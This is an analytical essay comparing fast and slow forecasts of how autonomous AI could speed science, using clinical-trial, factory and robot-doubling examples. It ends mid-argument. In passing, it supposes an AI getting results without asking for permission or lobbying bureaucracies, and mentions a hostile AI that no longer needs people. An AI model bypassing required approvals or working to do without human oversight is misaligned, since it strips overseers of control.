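# Would sufficiently autonomous AI remove the physical and institutional limits on the speed of science?

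## The claim, the limits it concerns and what autonomy means

An autonomous AI researcher is an AI system that runs the full research cycle, from choosing a question to acting on the result, without human direction or approval at each step. Forecasters disagree about how such systems would affect the pace of science. Much of the time in a research project goes to things other than thinking, such as waiting for cells to grow, instruments to become available and committees to meet, or persuading other scientists. Some forecasters hold that a sufficiently autonomous AI would find ways to shorten or avoid these delays. Others reply that the delays would stay much the same whether a person or an AI did the research.

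The two best-known statements of these views were published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI transforming the world soon after it takes over AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet, because real-world testing, safety and the consequences of errors put a "speed limit" on AI.

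### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The removal claim holds that a sufficiently autonomous AI would remove regulation, slow adoption and the limits of experiment as obstacles to science, so none of them needs its own solution. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* comes close to stating this outright. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that critics' calculations about what it cannot do no longer matter. AI companies could then turn superintelligence on the bottlenecks that still set the pace after everything else has sped up, "like influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape".

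The disagreement claim is that the fast and slow camps of forecasters differ mainly over whether AI of this kind is coming, and would expect much the same world if they agreed that it was. The camps are far apart at present. In an interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said that thoughtful people's estimates range from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to economic growth to AI pushing growth to 1,000% a year or more.

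The AI in question is usually called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two camps in Asterisk, defines it as AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and operate autonomously at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be a normal technology, which is the best support for the disagreement claim.

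Either claim can be true without the other. If both camps agreed that strong AGI would remove the limits, the disagreement claim would be true, but both camps could still be wrong about clinical trials. Or autonomy might remove the limits while the slow camp did not believe it would, and the camps would still disagree after everyone had accepted that the AI was coming.

Some of the actual disagreement looks like that. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if a panel of AI experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought it more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan predicts that AI's effect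 on the rest of the world will be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

### Where a research project waits

In a hypothetical project, a team wants to know whether a drug already on sale lowers inflammation in 200 patients three months after they start taking it.

Choosing the question and designing the study mostly involve reading, reasoning and writing, some of which AI already does very fast. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, which takes human editors 10 to 40 hours.

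The project then stops until an ethics committee approves it, which Hebenstreit and colleagues say takes between 50 and 138 days on average. After that, the team recruits patients, books clinic time and takes the first blood samples. Then it waits three months, because that is the period it is studying. Of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted, one mentioned an experiment that looked for an effect three months after the intervention, and another said that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a definite amount of time.

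The analysis is quick again, but publication is slow. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. Doctors then still have to read the result, believe it and change what they prescribe.

The committee, the follow-up and the peer review take between 260 and 350 days in total, and a researcher who thinks faster does not directly shorten any of them. But natural processes account for only about 90 of those days. Most of the rest is time spent waiting for people to act.

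### Four kinds of limit

Fixed time is the time a natural process takes, such as cell division or tumour growth, that better planning or faster machines do not shorten. Some times that seem fixed are actually set by the method used. Hebenstreit and colleagues report an automated materials platform that cut sintering, the heating of a powder until it fuses, from between two and six hours to ten minutes. The three months in the drug project can't be shortened this way, because the question itself requires a measurement at three months.

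Other delays come from shortages. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents generate 10,000 candidate compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the programme chooses six to synthesise, and two fit the instrument schedule. Smarter agents might pick a better two, but being smarter would not by itself add a third slot. In *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) describe real materials campaigns that can span more than ten facilities and need months of manual coordination. AI could plausibly take over the coordination. The shortage of expensive instruments is harder to fix, though money and factories would help, and some samples are irreplaceable.

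Permission is a decision that only a particular body has the authority to make, such as an ethics committee, a drug regulator, a safety office or whoever holds the budget. AI could shorten the parts of the wait caused by paperwork and queues, but the applicant cannot make the decision, however good the application is.

Uptake has no single gatekeeper, because reviewers, rival scientists, doctors and customers each decide for themselves whether and when to accept new work. Faster research can make this limit tighter. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes peer review as a way to ration expert attention, which degrades from within when AI-assisted submissions grow faster than the capacity to review them. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs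 and AI that actually does half of them. His gap includes regulatory hurdles as well as training and onboarding, so it combines permission with uptake. The two are worth separating because a government can quickly abolish a permit requirement but can't make doctors trust a result.

### What "removing" a limit could mean

Somebody who says that AI will remove one of these waits could mean any of five things. In the drug project they would look like this:

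- Doing the step faster. The AI writes such a good application that the committee needs one meeting where it used to need three.
- Running many steps in parallel. Twenty clinics enrol ten patients each in the same week, or the team tests ten drugs at once.
- Replacing the step with a prediction. A model forecasts the three-month result from the first week's blood samples, and nobody waits for the rest.
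- Moving the step elsewhere. The team runs the study in a country with a quicker committee.
- Changing the rule. The legislature exempts studies of drugs already on sale.

Using twenty clinics will speed up recruitment but won't shorten the three-month follow-up. A good prediction could make the follow-up unnecessary, but somebody has to complete a fair number of follow-ups to learn whether the prediction is good. As DeBardeleben points out, a model has no access to a measurement that nobody has made.

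Moving a step can also turn one kind of limit into another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes MoltJournal, a scientific journal built for autonomous research agents. Such a journal could save an AI researcher from waiting for human reviewers. Doctors would then have to decide whether to trust the journal, so slower uptake might offset the time saved on publication. Changing a rule requires someone with the power to change it, which is presumably why the AI Futures Project writes of influencing bureaucracies.

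### Duration and throughput

Reported speed-ups often depend on running work in parallel, so it matters whether they refer to duration or throughput. Duration is how long one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many projects finish each year. Suppose that a trial consists of nine months of work and three months of follow-up, that each laboratory runs one trial at a time, and that AI cuts the nine months of work to one week.

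| | One trial takes | Trials finished per year | Five trials in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 12 months | 1 | 5 years |
| Ten laboratories | 12 months | 10 | 5 years |
| One laboratory with AI | 14 weeks | about 3.7 | 70 weeks |
| Ten laboratories with AI | 14 weeks | about 37 | 70 weeks |

Ten laboratories are as good as one that works ten times faster if the trials address unrelated questions or the project is a search through many candidates. But if the design of each trial depends on the result of the last, the other nine laboratories don't make the fifth result arrive any sooner.

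Published figures can blur the difference between finishing each experiment sooner and running more experiments in the same time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry workflow that ran 688 experiments in eight days, handling sixteen samples in parallel. An experiment by hand takes about half a day, so they count a speed-up of roughly forty times. But the robot ran 43 batches, which works out to about four and a half hours per batch if it never stopped, or about half a working day. On these figures, it was no quicker than a chemist at any single experiment. The speed-up came from running sixteen at once and working through the night. Hebenstreit and colleagues likewise say that robotic systems gain mainly from parallel and continuous operation.

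### The three parts of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They separate this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, so "sufficiently autonomous" cannot just mean "sufficiently capable". A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program can have a lot if it does sums in the background all day unsupervised.

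This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits a robot called Adam with the first fully autonomous cycle of hypothesis and experiment, in 2009. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. Adam ran its own experiments, but only in one narrow, highly structured part of genomics.

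For the removal claim, autonomy means the ability to carry a whole piece of work through, choosing and taking the steps without human direction or approval at each one. This definition combines three things that a system can have separately: deciding alone, acting physically, and having the legal or institutional authority to act. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, was the first AI system to write a manuscript that passed peer review at a major workshop in the field. The system decides a great deal alone, but it does not act physically, since all its experiments are computational. Authority also stayed with people, as the human researchers obtained permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board.

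Forecasts of AI autonomy vary widely depending on whether they concern cognitive or physical abilities. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that has its own factories, mines and robots and could keep growing its population without human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty. Yet Cotra recalls Lee saying earlier that the necessary cognitive abilities might well exist within ten years. Much of their disagreement is about robotic hardware, including hands, motors and the cost of repairs.

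Definitions of autonomy tend to leave out whether a system has the authority to act without human approval. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) classes a system as only a "co-scientist" while people keep at least one of four tasks: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically executing the experiments, or interpreting the results. A system that took over all four would no longer be a co-scientist under this definition, but it would still need approval from an ethics committee. Hebenstreit and colleagues likewise define autonomy by cognitive and physical capability. In their most advanced scenario, the AI prepares the ethics application by itself, and humans give the final sign-off.

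In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each AI agent's capability, or what it can do, separately from its authority, or what the company allows it to do. Capability limits how much authority an agent can have but doesn't guarantee it that much, just as an employee who can do a job well may still need a signature. The authority an agent gets depends largely on whether anyone can reverse its mistakes. A programmer can undo a coding agent's changes, but nobody can recall commands that an agent has already sent to a chemical process.

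Cotra treats authority as a condition of very fast progress. She told Wiblin that for things to go "crazy fast" inside AI companies, AI systems have to do most of the management, approval and review, because with humans in those roles "things can only go so fast". If "sufficiently autonomous" includes the authority to approve one's own trials, the permission limit is removed by definition, but with no explanation of how an AI would get that authority. If it covers only deciding and acting, the claim that autonomy would remove the limit needs a further argument that people will grant the authority to a capable enough AI, or that such an AI will get its results without asking for permission.

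## The case that autonomous AI would remove the limits

The argument for the removal claim starts inside AI companies, before any AI runs a laboratory. Its best-known proponent is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. He and others who expect fast change have made their case in a scenario, essays and long interviews, and it comes down to five premises:

1. AI will automate AI research. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues describe this happening over the course of 2027.
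2. The resulting systems will outdo the best humans at all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why abilities should top out at the human level.
3. Whatever skilled people could overcome with effort, these systems will overcome faster. Kokotajlo argued this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast.
4. The systems can build the physical capacity they lack. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, estimate how quickly.
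5. After that, only the laws of physics set the pace. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, so a robot economy could in principle do the same.

If all five premises hold, a shortage of instruments, a slow committee and a sceptical profession are problems of a kind that people have solved before, and none needs its own solution. Fixed time would remain, because the fifth premise leaves nature's limits in place. The most defensible version of the claim is therefore that autonomy would remove every delay except those nature imposes.

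### From AI research to superintelligence

The scenario in *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
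| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long people without AI would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they forecast.

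Even in this scenario, experiments limit the pace. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its best AI, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets through about a year of thinking every week. But they speed up progress in algorithms only about fiftyfold, because the company doesn't have the computing power to run all the experiments it would like.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress so far had run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, by mid-2027 the leading company would have a coding AI that it would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. The group says its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it, so they are not evidence of how institutions would respond.

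For the second premise, the AI Futures Project argues from the variation in human talent. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Better tools raise the record further. Given this pattern, the group thinks it would be odd to conclude that the current champion has reached the limit of what is possible. It accepts that some fields, such as forecasting elections, may have little room left for improvement. This is a good argument against putting the limit at the human level, but it doesn't establish how far above that level the limit is, or how much a given improvement in thinking would speed up a laboratory.

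The argument depends heavily on whether superintelligence arrives before or after widespread automation. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Somebody who takes both seriously will expect a slow cycle in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the result to get smarter still. That could take decades. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to reach superintelligence first, while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do today. In his view, AI will already be far more capable than any person by the time regulations and factory construction begin to slow it down.

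### Turning car factories into robot factories

Kokotajlo thinks that a company with superintelligence would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, because robots and cars probably use similar materials and components. The company would make mining robots, construction robots, vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids. At first it would also hire millions of people, many of them unskilled, and an AI watching through each worker's phone would explain which part goes where.

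Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explained the timing in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released with the scenario. The fastest factory conversion the team could find was in the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers. They were producing a bomber an hour about three years after the decision to convert, in a process Alexander called a comedy of errors. The team guessed that a superintelligence could convert factories three times as fast if everything went right, or in about one year. By then it would be making a million robots a month, about four times Alexander's estimate of Tesla's car output. He did not expect money to be an obstacle, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

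Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a different multiplier, saying the team had guessed that superintelligence could transform an economy perhaps five times as fast as people managed in wartime, which would shorten three years to about seven months. He reasoned that Elon Musk builds up factories and companies much faster than other leading industrialists, so human ability in this area does not seem close to a limit. Kokotajlo argued that if Musk is twice as fast as they are, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

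This is a guess, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. SpaceX's record suggests that good management can save a lot of time, but not that each further improvement would save as much. At some point, most of the remaining time might be spent waiting for machines to arrive and tests to finish.

Rodriguez asked how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to learn new technology would slow the process. "Enormously", Kokotajlo replied, which is why it takes a whole year in the scenario. But he argued that the wartime economies had faced the same kinds of obstacle, so their record already includes the delay. He would change his mind if there were a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence could not get through any faster. Critics had suggested shortages of particular minerals, but he had looked into some of these and found none that came close to being such a bottleneck.

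That reply works better for factories than for medicine. Medical researchers may have to wait to see whether patients relapse. Bomber production had no comparable delay, so the wartime record is not evidence that a multiplier could shorten one.

A more detailed study of robot manufacturing makes the scenario look ambitious but not absurd. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They find that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car plant can switch products in six to ten months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gear units between a robot's motors and its joints. Current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

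Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superintelligence arrives, though not all of them are humanoids. In the scenario, AI thus does in about one year slightly more than people could plausibly do in three. Denain and Rivière's figures don't rule this out, because they assume ordinary human managers and largely leave out robots that help to build other robots. Whether the scenario's pace is realistic depends on the third premise and on a multiplier that nobody has been able to measure.

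### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar consider what could happen after the first factories are built. They use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in physical capacity once AI-run robots and factories can build more of themselves. Their work, which they describe as a rough research note, divides this process into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them in real time, improves factory processes and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output about tenfold, a figure they reach by multiplying three gains.

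| Gain | Factor | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | Studies suggest that a firm's very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Studies suggest that raising a firm two standard deviations would make it 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | about 2 | A guess about how many people would move from cognitive to physical work |

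The product is twelve, which they round to ten. Some evidence supports the first two factors, but it concerns differences between existing workers and firms. They assume that AI could bring nearly everyone up to the level of the best. The estimate could also be too cautious. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* relayed David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than the average, in which case copying them would gain far more. Either way, the gain is one-off, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

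Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. A whole set of factories must be able to produce everything needed to build another set, including the robots, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take once AI supplied all the thinking.

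One method estimates how fast physical capital could double by comparing the value factories add with the value of their capital. In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives the figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all the output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. This is too optimistic because human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running the factories day and night would more than make up for it. They then guess that better management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

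The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much, work worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building the new factories needed at great speed is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. If cheap AI then replaced the human thinking that goes into making a robot, the estimate might halve, to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

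The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both reach a year only after several rough corrections. The note is also inconsistent about the result, giving a first doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text but probably a few years in the appendix.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first in a series of posts on LessWrong, supports the shorter figure. It uses US government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with today's manufacturing methods. By this calculation, the economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything, and in around two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. Poorer ores and construction delays would slow this only modestly. But these figures are for an economy that has already shifted heavily towards mining, metals and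 machinery, and the series estimates that the United States would need several years to make that shift. Commenters questioned whether the supply of advanced chips could grow so quickly. The author doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, but had not investigated them in detail.

The doubling time would then shorten, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data on how fast this happens with robots. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The figure for the economy as a whole is three.

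If the number of robots first doubled in a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots after six years, and their number would be doubling roughly once a week. Reaching that point would take only two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling in the number of robots, and ten years if it doubled after every five. But if the first doubling took three years, in line with the appendix, the six years would become eighteen. So when scientists would get their new laboratories depends heavily on whether the first doubling takes a year or a few years.

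In the third stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, which Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls atomically precise manufacturing. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build up to complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit.

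These comparisons show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly under the right conditions. They are much weaker evidence about machines that would also have to make every other machine in a modern economy, and Davidson and Hadshar worry that fruit flies are too limited a model. They also extend the trend in costs until the Earth runs out of energy for more robots, at around 100 trillion humanoids. This gives a doubling time of a few days on their cautious assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones and less than a second on their aggressive ones. No factory could double in less than a second, so the extrapolation is meaningless at least on the aggressive assumptions.

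Davidson and Hadshar, who support the fast view, still expect physical growth to lag behind the growth in AI's cognitive abilities. They think it will start later, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on how people do them. They also expect it to be slower at first. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company that has designed a perfect robot will also need years to make millions of them, whereas it can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one. Some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion is under way, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure to run the experiments.

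### Would science speed up as well?

More factories could supply more instruments and laboratories, but discoveries might still depend on something else. Patel pressed Kokotajlo and Alexander on this for nearly half an hour, and their exchange is one of the best tests of the fast view.

His main objection was that invention is mostly tinkering. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and the Wright brothers seem to have worked largely by trial and error. The crucial ingredient often comes from an unrelated industry, as when deep learning had to wait for chips developed for video games. If progress happens this way, a million brilliant researchers in a data centre might not make much difference.

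Kokotajlo agreed that superintelligences would need a lot of real-world experience. He contrasted his scenario with older ones in which an AI works out nanotechnology by pure thought and emails the design to a laboratory. In *AI 2027* the systems learn by building and testing things in factories and laboratories across the economy. He expected them to do this faster than people because there would be around a million of them, they would think 50 to 100 times as fast as humans, and each would learn more from an experiment than the best human scientist could. He considered the last reason the most important.

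He also denied that discovery is mostly luck. If it were, large companies that try many things at random should beat small ones with a clear plan, yet OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken much bigger rivals. Alexander added that lucky discoveries tend to happen to very capable people with good equipment. The drug Ozempic came from research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. An AI could decide to catalogue every biological molecule instead of waiting for somebody to study the right animal. This is a reasonable answer to the point about luck, but Kokotajlo's examples come from software, where a researcher with good judgement can run another experiment as soon as a computer is free. They don't show how much good judgement helps when each experiment takes three months.

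Patel's next example was the "virtual cell", a computer simulation that many biologists hope to make good enough to test treatments on. He supposed that curing cancer depends on having one, and that somebody in the 1960s had asked a million superintelligences for a cure. They would first have had to invent modern chips, build the factories to make them, and then work through 40 years of improvements. Alexander accepted that this would be very slow if there were only one route to a cure, but he expected several, and thought the AIs would look for the one with the fewest bottlenecks. With a million new robots a month, they could also run many physical experiments.

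This argument depends entirely on whether a faster route exists, and building more robots can't guarantee that one does. More robots would also increase the number of tests more than they would shorten each one, since every test would still take as long as the disease takes to respond.

Alexander offered China's rapid development and SpaceX as evidence that very capable people can make decades of progress in much less time. Patel thought both examples counted against Alexander's argument. China could copy technology that the West had already developed, whereas the AIs would have nobody to copy from, and SpaceX needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways. Kokotajlo then asked how quickly a group of modern people in ancient Rome could bring about an industrial revolution if they knew roughly where they were heading but had none of the practical skills. Without them, it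 took about 2,000 years, so doing it in 200 would be a tenfold speed-up and doing it in 20 a hundredfold one. He said he didn't know which was more realistic.

Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed less about timing than their argument had suggested. Kokotajlo asked Patel to assume that superintelligences existed in early 2028 and that the US president strongly supported deploying them, and then to estimate when a robot economy could carry on without any humans. Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo summed this up as ten years instead of one, and said that they agreed on the core model. Others are much more doubtful. Timothy B. Lee told Cotra that the chance of such an economy within 20 years was less than 10%, though he was not assuming that superintelligence already existed.

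Kokotajlo's one-year estimate covers only the robot economy. He was less confident about how quickly cancer cures and nanotechnology would follow, and said the scenario would still work if nanotechnology took another hundred years. His main concern was when a hostile AI could do without people, which wouldn't require it to cure any diseases. Alexander put the chance of events moving as fast as the scenario at only about 20%.

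In the *AI 2027* scenario, new medicines arrive every week in mid-2028. They go through the US drug regulator faster than ever before, but still "excruciatingly" slowly. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases. *AI 2027* gives detailed reference points for how fast the robot factories would multiply, but it does not explain how anyone tested the cures so quickly.

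## The case that the limits bind however independent the AI is

Sceptics say that the limits would hold however capable and independent the AI became, and they have in mind steps such as testing new cures on people, which *AI 2027* leaves unexplained. They give three separate reasons. First, some knowledge comes only from slow or risky experience in the world, possibly including the knowledge an AI needs before it can work reliably alone. Second, if reasoning became abundant, science would still be short of things that reasoning cannot provide. Third, science could produce far more research without making more progress.

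### The speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their speed limit in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI changing society in stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. They expect delays at every stage, but the delay in how AI learns matters most for science.

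The program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but this took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which developers used to improve the software again. Each round of testing could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last, because a car's failures, unlike a chess program's, can hurt people.

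Software can also pass its tests and then fail in use. A tool the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions were partly based on the doctors' own diagnoses. The example shows that real-world use exposes errors, but a cleverer AI might have noticed this one without testing the tool in a hospital.

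Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations never write down much of what they know. An AI may therefore have to learn the work separately in each industry, or even in each company. Narayanan wrote in his slides for a World Bank conference, "Now AI needs to learn by doing."

If that is right, it is a serious problem for the removal claim, which assumes that AI companies can build autonomous AI first and then use it on the outside world. Developers would need years of access to hospitals, laboratories and offices to produce an AI reliable enough to work there alone, so they would have to work through the slow institutions before they had the autonomy meant to get round them.

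The speed limit also applies to acquiring new knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works will often require experiments on people. They think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI can't overcome such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI.

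The AI Futures Project has a good reply to the driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some drive passably after 10 to 20 hours. So the two decades show how much data AI has needed, not how long it takes to learn to drive. The project sees no reason why future systems should keep learning so inefficiently. It therefore treats data efficiency as a number to estimate in a forecast, and social knowledge as a skill like any other. Some people advance social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, and ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from.

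Cotra described one way this could happen. AI companies hope that practice in games, code and simulations will carry over to harder work, so that an AI might need 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million to become a lawyer. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against the speed limit. He told her the most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability that developers had produced mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He also said that closing the gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably would probably take a long time, but that this was "not logically required". The claim that autonomy has to come from slow deployment is therefore a forecast about how AI will learn, and better learning methods could prove it wrong.

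But better learning would not remove the need to show that a system is safe. If a system completes *n* independent trips without a serious failure, we can conclude from those trips alone, with 95% confidence, only that its serious failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trips would take about three million trips without a failure, whether it had learned from twenty hours of practice or twenty years. Other evidence can reduce that number. An examiner can pass a teenager after one short test because people have long experience with teenage drivers, but they have no such experience with a new kind of AI. A large fleet could finish three million trips quickly, but only by exposing the public to a risk of unknown size, which is the social cost that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

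The comparison with a teenager learning to drive is even weaker for drug research, because millions of people already know how to drive, whereas a trial is meant to establish something nobody knows. A more efficient learner might need fewer patients but would still have to wait for the follow-up. ChatGPT's conversations also wouldn't contain information about the effects of a drug that nobody had taken. They might contain a good deal about economic policies that governments have already tried, so the reply is stronger for social science than for medicine.

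The two sides also disagree about whose behaviour sets the pace. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters do, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. Those figures are old. The disagreement matters less for discovery than for treatment, because one bold laboratory can discover a drug, but most patients will get it only when ordinary doctors prescribe it.

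Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the speed limit would hold for every possible AI. In a footnote to their guide, they say their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of that sort. These caveats are hard to reconcile with their argument that the limits lie outside the AI. If self-improvement can't affect those limits, it shouldn't make the thesis less likely to be true. If it can, the limits hold only up to some level of ability. The second reading fits better with their admission that they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

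In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI capabilities do in the years before that point. They describe the opposing view as technological determinism, in which superintelligence transforms society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks".

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

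DeBardeleben's argument does not depend on how AI learns. It assumes from the start that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that they can do with a computer, and asks what would limit science then. DeBardeleben calls the answer the scarcity inversion. Reasoning becomes plentiful, and four other things become the scarce resources. In the earlier example of a search for a material that survives an extreme environment, they work like this:

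| Scarce resource | What it decides | In the materials search |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which questions and proposals deserve more work | Simulations cut 10,000 compositions to 40, and the programme picks 6 to make |
| Physical access | Which proposals get an experiment or observation | The instrument schedule has room for 2 |
| Validation | Which conclusions the evidence supports, and how firmly | Somebody has to check the measurements against calibration records, the history of each sample and the assumptions in the models |
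| Institutional choice | Whether to act on a result or accept a risk, and who is responsible | A project leader may have to choose between the most informative candidate and the one an urgent mission needs |

Only two of the 10,000 compositions reach an instrument, so choosing those two better could help a great deal. If ten of the 10,000 would survive the extreme environment, a programme that picked two at random would find a survivor in about one campaign in 500. If it ranked the compositions well enough that half of its top choices survived, it would find at least one survivor in about three campaigns out of four, with no extra instrument time.

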